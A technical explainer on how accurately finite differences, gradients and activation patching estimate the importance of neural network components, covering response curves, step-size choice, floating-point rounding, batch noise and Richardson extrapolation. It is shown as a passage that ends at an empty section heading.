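# Accuracy of finite-difference sensitivity and attribution estimates for neural network internals

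## What is being estimated: slopes, finite effects and the response curve

One common way to find out which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given behavior is to change one part and measure how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behavior through its internal computations, do this with attention heads, neurons, whole layers and individual weights. Each part tested requires a separate run of the network, which adds up to a lot of computation in a large language model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of a change from a gradient, which standard software computes for all parts in one backward pass. Both methods produce scores with some numerical error, whose size depends on how large the change is, on the floating-point format (how many bits the computer uses to store each number), and on how the output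 curves between the starting point and the end point.

### Components and metrics

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, is a running total that each layer adds to. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes it as a central communication channel that the other parts read from and write to. Those parts are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately through units called neurons. The network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

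A component is any part of the network that a researcher wants to score. It can be as large as the residual stream at one layer and position, or as small as a single neuron or weight. A component's activation is its value on a particular input, usually a vector.

Scoring also requires a metric, a single number computed from the output. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a natural metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Another is the probability of "Paris".

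### Activation patching as a measurement

Activation patching means running the network with one component's activation replaced by the activation from a different run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
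2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component with its saved value from the clean run.

If the third run gives "Paris" and the second does not, the component probably carries information that the answer depends on. The network recomputes everything downstream of the replaced activation, so the change in output includes all of the component's indirect effects on the answer.

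Let a be the component's activation in the run that the researcher intends to modify, and let a + δ be its activation in the other run. The difference δ is the patch direction. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of this one activation, with the prompt and the rest of the computation fixed. The patching effect is then M(a + δ) − M(a). Activation patching measures this effect directly, with no approximation apart from rounding, so researchers use it as the reference for judging methods that need less computation. However, it requires a separate forward pass for each component.

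### The response curve

The patched run shows what happens at the far end of the patch direction. To see what happens on the way there, shift the component by only a fraction t of the patch direction:

f(t) = M(a + tδ)

This function is the response curve. At t = 0 the network runs unchanged, and at t = 1 it runs with the full patch. In between, the component holds a blend of the two activations, and this blend may not correspond to any real input.

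A researcher might want any of the following from this curve:

- **The slope at the start, f′(0).** This is the sensitivity, the response to an infinitesimal shift. By the chain rule it equals ∇M(a) · δ, the gradient of the metric multiplied entry by entry with the patch direction and summed.
- **The patching effect, f(1) − f(0).** This is the response to the full replacement.
- **The average slope, ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt.** This is the mean of the slopes at every point between t = 0 and t = 1.

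The average slope equals the patching effect when only one component changes, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the same identity to write the effect of zeroing one input feature as the feature's value times its average partial derivative. If many components change together, the theorem still gives their total effect, but the share attributed to one component may differ from the effect of patching it alone. This matters for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path.

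In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured response curves at 50 evenly spaced values of t. They replaced the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token position, and recorded how far the final activations moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the curves for dissimilar prompts were flat, rose sharply, then flattened again, while those for similar prompts were nearly straight. For the dissimilar pairs, the logit difference between the top two predictions followed much the same S-shaped curve. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump grew steeper with model size and with training.

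The S shape is not universal. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but noted Gemma as an exception. More recently, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reported plateaus around the original activation in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, although they rotated the activation at constant length instead of moving it along a straight line. Syed and colleagues found a concave curve for one connection between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. Because a concave curve is steepest at the start, the initial slope overstated the patching effect. The S-shaped curves also come from replacing an entire residual-stream vector near the start of the network. Patching a single head or neuron changes much less of the network's state, so its curve may well be straighter.

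### A running example

A simple function with the same S shape makes these quantities concrete:

f(t) = σ(4t − 2), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope of the example is f′(t) = 4 f(t) (1 − f(t)).

| t | f(t) | f′(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.420 |
| 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.420 |

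The patching effect is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762, and the average slope is also 0.762. The sensitivity is only 0.420, because the curve starts shallow and steepens toward the middle.

### "Error" depends on the target

The accuracy of a finite-difference estimate depends on which quantity it is meant to estimate. Shifting the component by one hundredth of the patch direction and dividing the change in f by 0.01 gives 0.426, which is about 1.5% higher than the sensitivity and 44% lower than the patching effect. Applying the full shift instead gives 0.762, which is exactly the patching effect but 81% higher than the sensitivity.

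Some methods in this field use a small finite difference to estimate a slope. Their users can choose the step size and shrink it until rounding error becomes a problem. Other methods use a slope to predict a large finite difference. Attribution patching, for example, uses f′(0) as its prediction of the patching effect. The two inputs fix the length of the patch, so there is no step size to tune. Computing the gradient more precisely does not help either. In the running example, a perfect gradient still gives a prediction of 0.420, while the patching effect is 0.762.

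Units are a separate source of confusion. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two investments, in which final capital equals 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment has the larger gradient, since each dollar in it returns almost ten times as much. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one. The ranking reverses entirely because of how far each input lies from zero, since the model is linear and has no curvature.

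The slope f′(0) already includes that distance, because it is the gradient multiplied by δ. For a linear model it therefore equals the patching effect, so any gap between the two must come from bending in the response curve. Some papers leave the distance out. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses "sensitivity" for the response to a unit change in a feature, without multiplying by the size of the actual change.

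### Taylor's formula and what it assumes

Taylor's formula gives the size of the gap between a slope and a finite effect. For a step of size h along the response curve:

f(h) = f(0) + h f′(0) + R(h), where R(h) = ∫₀ʰ (h − s) f″(s) ds

The first two terms describe the line tangent to the curve at 0. The remainder R(h) is the difference between the curve and that line at h, and it depends on the second derivative f″, the rate at which the curve's slope changes. The formula is exact if f″ exists and is continuous between 0 and h.

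The remainder R determines the error in both kinds of method. Using the slope to estimate the full patching effect gives an error of R(1), which is 0.762 − 0.420 = 0.342 in the running example. If a small finite difference is used to approximate the slope, the error is R(h)/h, or roughly h f″(0)/2. The running example has f″(0) = 1.279, so a step of 0.01 should give an error of about 0.0064, which accounts for the 0.426 above.

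One more derivative gives a finer version of the formula:

f(1) = f(0) + f′(0) + ½ f″(0) + remainder

For a network component, f″(0) equals δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) bound the remainder after the second-order term by assuming that the Hessian exists, is continuous near the patch segment, and changes from its value at the starting point by at most L₃ times the distance moved. The remainder is then at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch direction.

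Many transformer parts meet this condition. Zhang and Wang note that the activation functions GeLU and SiLU have bounded third derivatives, that the softmax is smooth, and that normalization layers are smooth unless their input has zero variance. The older activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, does not meet the condition because its slope jumps at zero. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) accept that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks and analyze a smooth substitute.

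Nobody knows L₃ in advance, so Zhang and Wang estimated it by probing the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A bound using the true L₃ would always hold, so the exceptions suggest that three points sometimes miss the place where the curvature changes fastest.

The remainder can also be large for a smooth function. The running example has derivatives of every order, but its straight-line prediction misses almost half of the patching effect. Adding more Taylor terms would not necessarily fix this. The Taylor series of σ(4t − 2) around t = 0 converges only for t up to about 0.93, so it diverges at the full patch.

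### Choices that change the target

Numerical error is the difference between an estimate and its target. The target depends on the contrasting input, the baseline and the metric, and changing any one of these can change a score far more than numerical error does.

The size of a patching effect depends on the contrasting input. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, by swapping the key words for similar ones and by adding strong random noise to the vectors that represent the key words. When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. Both sets of scores were measured directly, so a better estimator would not reconcile them, because the two corruptions define different patching effects. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushes the network into states that did not occur in training, and they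 recommend word swaps where possible.

The effect of a patch also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component C that is active only when both A and B carry the correct information. Copying A's clean activation into a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still corrupted. Copying A's corrupted activation into a clean run breaks the behavior. A's patching effect is zero in one direction and large in the other, and both results are correct. Because the rest of the network is in a different state in each case, the response curve for one direction is generally not the other curve read backwards. A third option is to replace the activation with zeros. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, offers all three, and its documentation lists them as measures of necessity,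 sufficiency and the effect of removal.

Measuring effects in probability can miss components that hurt performance. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the probability of the correct name was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The probability metric missed a head known to hurt performance, but the logit difference detected it.

The choice of metric also affects how hard the estimation is. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference between two answers linearly from −2 to 2, and the network chooses only between those answers. The probability of the first answer is then σ(4t − 2), the running example, whose initial slope is well below the patching effect. If the metric is the logit difference instead, the response curve is a straight line, so the slope and the patching effect are both 4. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than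 the other common metrics, partly because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. But this linearity applies only to the last step of the computation, and the effect of a patch in an early layer must first pass through all the nonlinear layers in between.

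## One step size: truncation error against rounding error

Unlike a gradient, a finite difference needs a separate run for each component, so it is rarely the most efficient way to score many components on one metric. It is mainly useful for checking gradients and for cases where exact differentiation is slow or the software does not support it.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) uses a finite difference to estimate how the log-probability of every possible next token responds to a shift of the weights in one direction. This takes two forward passes for the whole vocabulary. The exact alternative lacked support for some common operations, including an efficient implementation of attention.

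### Forward and central differences

The simplest version compares the shifted run with the unchanged one:

D₊(h) = (f(h) − f(0)) / h

The truncation error of the forward difference, which comes from leaving out the higher terms in Taylor's formula, is roughly (h/2) f″(0). Halving the step h therefore roughly halves this error.

The central difference shifts the component both ways:

D₀(h) = (f(h) − f(−h)) / 2h

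The Taylor series for f(h) and f(−h) contain the same f(0) and f″(0) terms, which cancel in the subtraction. The first term left over comes from the third derivative:

D₀(h) = f′(0) + (h²/6) f‴(0) + smaller terms

Halving the step now cuts the error to about a quarter. In the running example, where the true slope at 0 is 0.420, the two formulas give:

| Step h | Forward difference | Error | Central difference | Error |
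|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.068 | 0.424 | 0.0041 |
| 0.05 | 0.453 | 0.033 | 0.421 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.426 | 0.0064 | 0.420 | 0.00004 |

To score n components, the central difference needs 2n runs, while the forward difference needs only n + 1 because every component shares the same unchanged run. But to match the accuracy of the central difference at h = 0.1, the forward difference would need a step of about 0.006, and rounding error grows as the step shrinks.

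### Machine epsilon and cancellation

A computer stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits. A format's machine epsilon, written ε, is the gap between 1 and the next larger number it can represent. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores seven binary digits after the leading 1, so its machine epsilon is 1/128, or about 0.0078. FP16, the other common one, stores ten and has a machine epsilon of about 0.001. The 32-bit format, FP32, has a machine epsilon of about 0.0000001. Rounding a number to the nearest value a format can represent changes it by at most ε/2 times the number's size.

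An error of that size is often harmless in a single output. It matters much more when the researcher subtracts two nearly equal outputs, because the matching leading digits drop out and the rounding errors make up a large share of what remains. Numerical analysts call this cancellation. Dividing by a small h then magnifies the error.

Suppose a computer evaluates the running example exactly and rounds only the final values to BF16. Near f(0) = 0.119, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. The forward difference at h = 0.1 is still 0.488. At h = 0.001, rounding changes it from 0.421 to 0.488. At h = 0.0005, the estimate is 0.977, more than twice the true slope. At h = 0.0001, f(0) and f(h) round to the same number, so the estimate is zero.

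Rounding can also erase the perturbation before it reaches the rest of the network. In BF16, for example, adding 0.001 to an activation entry of 1 gives 1. If every entry rounds back to its original value, the shifted run is identical to the unchanged run. A score of exactly zero from a small step in low precision is therefore weak evidence that a component has no effect.

Rounding error also grows with the size of the metric. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a difference between two logits near 20 can be wrong by up to 0.125, even if the true difference is only 0.3. FP32 numbers in that range are about 0.000002 apart.

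### The V-shaped error curve

Truncation error grows with the step and rounding error shrinks with it, so some intermediate step gives the smallest total. Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, model the total error of a central difference as

E(h) ≈ a·h² + b·ε/hᵏ

Here k is the order of the derivative, 1 for a slope and 2 for a second derivative. The constant a is proportional to the derivative of order k + 2, and b is proportional to the size of f. The power hᵏ appears because the formula for the k-th derivative divides by it. For example, the central estimate of f″(0) is (f(h) − 2f(0) + f(−h)) / h², so its rounding error grows faster than a slope's as the step shrinks.

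On logarithmic axes, the two terms form a V. Rounding dominates the left arm and truncation dominates the right. At the bottom, the derivative of E is zero:

2a·h = k·b·ε / hᵏ⁺¹

Solving for h gives the optimal step:

h_opt = (k·b / 2a)^(1/(k+2)) · ε^(1/(k+2))

The forward difference has a truncation error proportional to h rather than h², so its optimal step scales with the square root of ε. The table gives the part of the optimal step that depends only on the format.

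| Format | Stored digits | Machine epsilon ε | Slope, forward: ε^(1/2) | Slope, central: ε^(1/3) | Second derivative, central: ε^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 52 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| FP32 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0049 | 0.019 |
| FP16 | 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.031 | 0.099 | 0.18 |
| BF16 | 7 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.088 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The best step is the tabulated value times a constant that depends on the function and the units of h, so the tabulated values are scales rather than recommended settings. In the running example, the constant for the central slope is about 0.4 if we count only the worst-case rounding of the final outputs. The best step is then roughly 0.002 in FP32 and 0.08 in BF16. A real network also rounds inside every layer, which raises b and makes the best step larger.

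Even at the best step size, the error of a central difference scales with ε^(2/3), which is about 0.00002 in FP32 and 0.04 in BF16. Under the right conditions, Richardson extrapolation can reduce this error by combining estimates from several step sizes, and the complex-step method can reduce it by avoiding the subtraction.

### Measurements on small networks

Mikulski and Uhl tested this model on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to make their output satisfy a differential equation. Their training loss therefore contains derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. The test networks had four hidden layers of 128 or 256 neurons and used tanh, a smooth activation function. For a randomly initialized network, Mikulski and Uhl compared central differences with exact derivatives at 1,024 or 2,048 input points, over a range of step sizes.

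The errors formed the expected V, and the best steps in FP64, FP32 and BF16 followed the cube-root scaling. In BF16 the best step was about 0.3, which is comparable to the size of the equations' whole domain. One test problem, for example, runs from −1 to 1 in space. A step that large gives the average slope over much of the solution instead of the local slope, so Mikulski and Uhl conclude that BF16 has no usable window of step sizes. They rule out half-precision formats generally, although they did not test FP16, which has three more binary digits of precision than BF16.

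The constant in front of the scaling is unknown in advance, so they find the best step by experiment:

1. Choose a set of candidate steps, such as 50 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ for FP32.
2. Compute exact derivatives at a sample of input points, to serve as a reference.
3. Compute the finite differences at the same points for every candidate step.
4. Keep the step with the smallest root-mean-square error.

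The best step size can change greatly as a network trains. On one problem, it changed by more than a factor of ten at a single recalibration. In runs of 20,000 iterations, recalibrating every 4,000 iterations worked as well as recalibrating at every iteration, but accuracy fell on some problems when the interval reached 10,000.

A researcher studying a finished network does not need to account for training, but the constant still depends on the ratio between the function's size and its third derivative. That ratio can differ between layers, components and prompts, so a step that works for one attention head may be a poor choice for another. It makes sense to calibrate on a sample from each type of component at each depth, and to plot the whole error curve, because a broad, flat bottom leaves more room for variation than a narrow one.

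The curve can also reveal a mistake in the setup. Mikulski and Uhl tried their procedure on a network whose self-attention layers let input points influence one another. They shifted all the points together, but their reference derivatives described shifts of one point at a time, so the finite differences didn't match the derivatives at any step size. The same thing could happen in a language model if the finite difference shifts a component at every token position and the reference gradient covers only one.

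Higher derivatives need more numerical precision. On a plate-bending problem that requires fourth derivatives, finite differences gave a final error of 0.048% in FP64 and 0.098% in FP32, though the FP32 results varied a lot between runs. Exact differentiation gave 0.048% in FP64 and 0.052% in FP32. Mikulski and Uhl attribute the loss of accuracy with finite differences in FP32 to division by h⁴. In FP64, finite differences were the better choice for this problem because they matched the accuracy of exact differentiation in a third of the time and with less than a fifth of the memory.

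### A workable step in BF16

The antidistillation experiments appear to contradict the finding on BF16. They aim to protect a language model from distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's output. The method favors tokens that would make the second model worse if it trained on them. To score the tokens, it uses a stand-in for the second model and computes the gradient g of a loss that measures performance on some task. It then takes a forward difference over all the weights at once, comparing the stand-in's log-probabilities at its original weights θ with those at θ + hg.

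Savani and colleagues compared the approximation with exact derivatives on GPT-2 Large in BF16. They found the same trade-off, with rounding error in the perturbation at small steps, truncation error at large ones, and a range in between that worked well. Their main experiments, on larger models, use h = 10⁻⁴. They advise choosing the step on the exact model being studied, because the best step depends heavily on model size and precision.

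The two results are compatible, partly because the numbers 10⁻⁴ and 0.3 are in different units. Mikulski and Uhl's step is a distance in the network's input coordinates. The antidistillation step multiplies a gradient, so the weights move 10⁻⁴ times the gradient's length, which could be large or small.

The measures of error also differ. Savani and colleagues collect the estimates for all tokens into one vector and report the sine of the angle between it and the exact vector. This error is zero even if every estimate is double the exact value. That suits their purpose because the sampling method multiplies the scores by an adjustable constant. Mikulski and Uhl need the derivatives themselves, so doubling every value would be a serious error.

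Perturbing many weights at once probably also helps. In BF16, a small shift to a single large weight may be lost to rounding. When hundreds of millions of weights shift together, those close to zero still move, because the format's spacing is finer there. Some of the rounding errors in the weights that move should also cancel in the output. Neither paper isolates this effect.

Scores for individual components are more vulnerable to error because each component requires its own perturbation, with its own curvature and rounding errors. The scores may not all be off by the same factor, so the ranking of components can be wrong even if each score has the right sign. The result on GPT-2 Large supports using BF16 to estimate the direction of many outputs under one shared perturbation, but it provides little evidence that BF16 can reliably compare the sizes of separate small effects.

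### Exact derivatives also contain rounding error

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation in the network. It is usually called exact because it has no step size, and therefore no truncation error, and never divides the difference of two similar outputs by a small number. Its results still contain rounding error, because the computer rounds every intermediate derivative and evaluates each one at activations that already contain rounding errors.

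Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency*, compared BF16 with FP32 in image-generating diffusion models with 0.6 and 2 billion parameters. At 100 evenly spaced points in the generation process, they computed the network's output and its Jacobian-vector product, which is the derivative of all outputs along one chosen direction. For a component and its patch direction, this product is the exact derivative that a finite difference approximates. The relative error from BF16 was considerably larger for the derivative than for the output.

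A BF16 network can therefore give poor gradients even when its outputs look accurate. If the reference derivative used for calibration comes from a BF16 run, the bottom of the V-shaped error curve partly reflects errors in the reference, and the step that appears best may be the one whose errors match them.

Zheng and colleagues also tried using a finite difference for part of the derivative, the response to the time variable, which specifies how much noise the image contains in a diffusion model. The exact derivative was unstable because the network encodes time with rapidly oscillating functions. A finite difference with a step of 10⁻⁴ was stable for image models with 2 billion parameters, but unstable for models with more than 10 billion parameters and for video. At that scale, Zheng and colleagues returned to the exact derivative and stabilized it by keeping the layers that encode time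 in FP32.

### Batch size, GPU and precision as a noise floor

The error model above assumes that the same input always gives the same output, which is often untrue on a GPU. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and in many GPU routines the order depends on how many inputs are processed together. A prompt can therefore produce different activations in a batch of four than in a batch of sixteen.

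In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured these differences in three language models. For each prompt, he compared activations at the last token across batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. The table gives the median distance between two runs as a fraction of the activation's length.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.010 | 0.0013 | 0 |
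| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0049 | overflow | 0.0000005 |

BF16 was about eight times as noisy as FP16, which matches its three fewer binary digits of precision. In Gemma, changing the batch size in BF16 moved the activations slightly more than switching from FP32 to BF16 did. However, FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and Gemma's activations exceeded that limit, which made its FP16 results useless.

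The zeros for FP32 need careful interpretation because the two 8-billion-parameter models ran in FP32 on a different GPU from the one used for all the Gemma runs. At least 99.9% of the activation vectors were identical in every bit, but Khatri cannot tell whether the model or the GPU explains the contrast with Gemma. The same confound affects his FP32-to-BF16 comparisons for those two models.

These differences limit how small a perturbation can usefully be. In BF16, a shift of less than about 1% of an activation's length is smaller than the typical change from rearranging the batch. The shift's effect may still be detectable, because the noise is spread over many directions and the shift is in only one. But Khatri found that the noise is largest in the directions in which activations vary most, and a patch direction may well lie along those.

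A safer approach is to measure the metric's noise directly, by running the unchanged prompt in several batch arrangements and recording the standard deviation s of the metric. If the noise in the two shifted runs is independent and also has standard deviation s, the central difference has a standard error of s / (√2·h).

*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) compares the losses of language models trained on the same data in different orders, with noise floors of roughly 0.00002 in FP32 and 0.0001 in BF16. If a metric with the running example's response curve had this much noise, keeping the standard error of the slope below 1% would require a step of at least 0.003 in FP32 and 0.017 in BF16. The two noise floors differ by a factor of five, while the machine epsilons differ by a factor of 65,536, so the format alone is a poor guide to the noise in a particular metric.

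Some of this noise can be avoided by using the same GPU, software and batch shape for both shifted runs. Mikulski and Uhl put all the shifted copies of an input into a single batch, which also saves time. PyTorch's deterministic mode makes repeated runs agree only when the batch shape stays fixed, so it is not enough by itself. Some serving software now offers routines that give the same result for any batch size.

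The text should also be the same in both runs of a finite difference. When Khatri let the models generate text in BF16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts. By the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases. If the text differs, the finite difference mixes the effect of the perturbation with that of the text.

### Scaling the step and choosing the precision

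A fixed h does not mean the same thing for every component. The component moves a distance of h‖δ‖, while its rounding noise is roughly proportional to its own length ‖a‖. Khatri's measurements support the second point, since the relative noise was almost unrelated to the activation's length. A sensible approach is to choose the relative size of the shift, r, and work out the step from it:

h = r‖a‖ / ‖δ‖

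In BF16, r = 0.1 makes the shift about ten times as large as the typical batch-size noise. If ‖a‖ is 100 and ‖δ‖ is 50, then h = 0.2. At that step, the forward difference in the running example is 0.561 (34% too high) and the central difference is 0.435 (about 4% too high). Low precision requires large steps, which strengthens the case for central differences. In FP32, r = 0.001 is a reasonable starting point for calibration, since it is still far above the noise in the table.

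This rule needs adjusting in some cases. A neuron whose activation is zero on the current input provides no scale for the step, so its typical size over many inputs is a better reference. Language models also have a few very large entries in the residual stream, which can dominate ‖a‖ and make the step larger than the other entries require. Finally, the rule accounts only for noise. If the response curve bends sharply near the starting point, even the largest step with acceptable truncation error may be too small to rise above the noise, and then no single step will work in that format.

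Higher precision is the direct remedy, and it often matters only for part of the computation. Converting BF16 weights to FP32 loses nothing, because FP32 can represent every BF16 number. The following operations benefit most:

- **Forming the perturbed values.** The sum a + hδ should be in FP32, and so should the layers that process it, or the next BF16 operation may round the shift away. Sweeney forms perturbed weights in FP32 even when the model's stored weights are in BF16.
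- **Computing the metric.** The final logits, the softmax and the subtraction between runs are all exposed to cancellation. Converting the logits to FP32 after a BF16 operation has produced them does not recover the lost digits.
- **Computing reference gradients and second derivatives.** Sweeney uses FP32 for all Hessian-vector products, including those for BF16 models.
- **Converting sensitive scalar inputs.** Zheng and colleagues use FP64 to convert between different definitions of the time variable, which adds almost nothing to the cost.

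Whether the whole network needs FP32 depends on the size of the effect. Sweeney ran one model in BF16 because the loss difference was about 0.007, far above the noise. A smaller model had a difference of about 0.0001, so Sweeney ran it entirely in FP32, and even then only 28 of 90 trials exceeded the preset threshold. Larger models may not fit in memory in FP32. The FP32 weights of Khatri's 8-billion-parameter models did not fit on the GPU used for the 16-bit runs. A researcher can then run a sample of components in FP32 on a larger machine and use the results to check the BF16 scores for the rest.

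## Several step sizes: extrapolation and other ways to cancel error

Higher precision reduces rounding error but not truncation error. Researchers can reduce truncation error by running the network at several step sizes and combining the results so that the leading error terms cancel. This works when the response curve is smooth enough for the truncation error to shrink predictably with step size. The method is used only to estimate the sensitivity f′(0), because a single patched run measures the patching effect directly.

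### Richardson extrapolation

The Taylor series gives the forward difference at a step of h and at half that step:

D₊(h) = f′(0) + (h/2) f″(0) + (h²/6) f‴(0) + …

D₊(h/2) = f′(0) + (h/4) f″(0) + (h²/24) f‴(0) + …

The f″(0) term is half as large in the second line. Doubling that line and subtracting the first removes the term:

2D₊(h/2) − D₊(h) = f′(0) − (h²/12) f‴(0) + …

This is called Richardson extrapolation, after the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson. It requires knowing that the leading error is proportional to h, but not the value of f″(0).

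The error series of the central difference contains only even powers of h, so halving the step cuts the leading error to a quarter. The weights change accordingly:

(4D₀(h/2) − D₀(h)) / 3 = f′(0) − (h⁴/480) f⁽⁵⁾(0) + …

In the running example, where the true slope is 0.41997, the two versions give:

| Method | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 | Combined | Error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.4878 | 0.4530 | 0.4181 | −0.0018 |
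| Central | 0.4240 | 0.4210 | 0.41999 | 0.00002 |

Both combinations are more accurate than the estimates they combine, but the forward one is rarely worth using. Scoring n components with it takes 2n + 1 runs, while plain central differences at h = 0.05 take 2n runs and have a smaller error, 0.0010. Forward extrapolation is mainly useful when a negative shift makes no sense, as with a learned feature whose activation cannot fall below zero.

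### The extrapolation table and the five-point formula

With a third step size, the researcher has two extrapolated estimates and can combine those as well. *Computing Sensitivities in Reaction Networks using Finite Difference Methods* (Yip and Sauro, 2021) arranges the central-difference version as a table in which each new column removes one more term of the error series. The first combination uses weights of 4 and −1 and divides by 3. The second uses 16 and −1 and divides by 15, and the third would use 64 and −1 and divide by 63.

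| Step | Central difference | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4240446 | | |
| 0.05 | 0.4210058 | 0.4199928 | |
| 0.025 | 0.4202331 | 0.4199755 | 0.4199743 |

The last entry matches the true slope to all seven digits.

The first combination is a familiar formula in disguise. Writing out the central differences gives

(4D₀(h/2) − D₀(h)) / 3 = [f(−h) − 8f(−h/2) + 8f(h/2) − f(h)] / 6h

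which is the standard five-point formula with a spacing of h/2. The fifth point is the unchanged run, which has a weight of zero.

Yip and Sauro calculated how strongly each enzyme controls a chain of chemical reactions, a problem much like scoring the components of a neural network. For a three-step chain, the full extrapolation table had absolute errors of around 10⁻¹⁴, far smaller than those of the simpler formulas. It was also the slowest method in a test on a different reaction network, where 1,000 calculations took 179 milliseconds, compared with 76 for the five-point formula and 25 for central differences. Yip and Sauro recommend central differences for speed, the five-point formula where derivatives change quickly, and the full table only when the highest accuracy is needed.

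Reaching errors as small as 10⁻¹⁴ requires 64-bit arithmetic and a smooth function that returns the same value every time. A language model running in BF16 meets neither requirement, so a researcher should first check that the error series holds.

### Checking the order of convergence

Suppose the leading error is proportional to hᵖ, so that p is 1 for forward differences and 2 for central ones. Each halving of the step then divides the error by 2ᵖ, and the gaps between successive estimates shrink by the same factor:

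[D(h) − D(h/2)] / [D(h/2) − D(h/4)] ≈ 2ᵖ

The ratio should therefore be about 2 for forward differences and 4 for central ones. With steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the running example gives 2.08 and 3.93, so extrapolation is safe. If the ratio is close to 4, we can also estimate the error of D₀(h/2) as about a third of the gap between D₀(h) and D₀(h/2). At h = 0.1 this gives 0.0010, which is correct.

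The check fails at larger steps. At steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the central differences are 0.439, 0.482 and 0.443. The estimates rise and then fall, so the ratio of successive changes is negative (−1.1). A researcher who skipped the check and extrapolated from the first two estimates would get 0.496, which is 18% too high, while the estimates themselves were only 5% and 15% too high.

The ratio also becomes erratic when the steps are too small, because rounding error doesn't shrink with the step and the gaps stop narrowing. But a ratio above the expected value can be harmless. If f‴(0) is nearly zero, the next term of the central series dominates and the ratio approaches 16.

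The same two limits apply when a finite difference is used to check a gradient. *GradRepair-ODE* (Bi and Chia, 2026) studies neural ordinary differential equations, networks that compute their output by solving a differential equation numerically. It compares each training gradient with central differences of the loss in several directions, and treats a disagreement in sign as meaningful only if neither truncation nor rounding error dominates at the chosen step. When a trajectory contained a sudden event, such as a jump, the method rejected the update because ordinary gradient calculations assume a smooth trajectory.

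### What two estimates reveal by disagreeing

If two estimates differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more, because the true value cannot be closer than d/2 to both. This bound does not assume smoothness, so it holds even when the error series fails. In the failed example above, the estimates of 0.439 and 0.482 differ by 0.043, so at least one has an error of 0.021 or more. The larger of the two actual errors is 0.062.

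Estimates from two step sizes can agree and still be wrong. In the running example, the forward differences at steps of 1 and 0.5 are exactly equal because the curve is symmetric about its midpoint, but their shared value of 0.762 is 81% too high. A third step of 0.25 gives 0.599, which shows that the estimate still depends on the step size.

Close agreement between two step sizes can also be misleading in a real network. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, predicted patching effects in the language model Qwen3-32B by averaging gradients along the patch. They divided the path into 8 intervals and then into 16. The two results differed by 0.0016 on average, but the predictions missed the measured patching effects by 0.13 on average. Using the difference between the two grids as an error estimate would therefore have understated the error by a factor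 of about 80.

### How extrapolation amplifies noise

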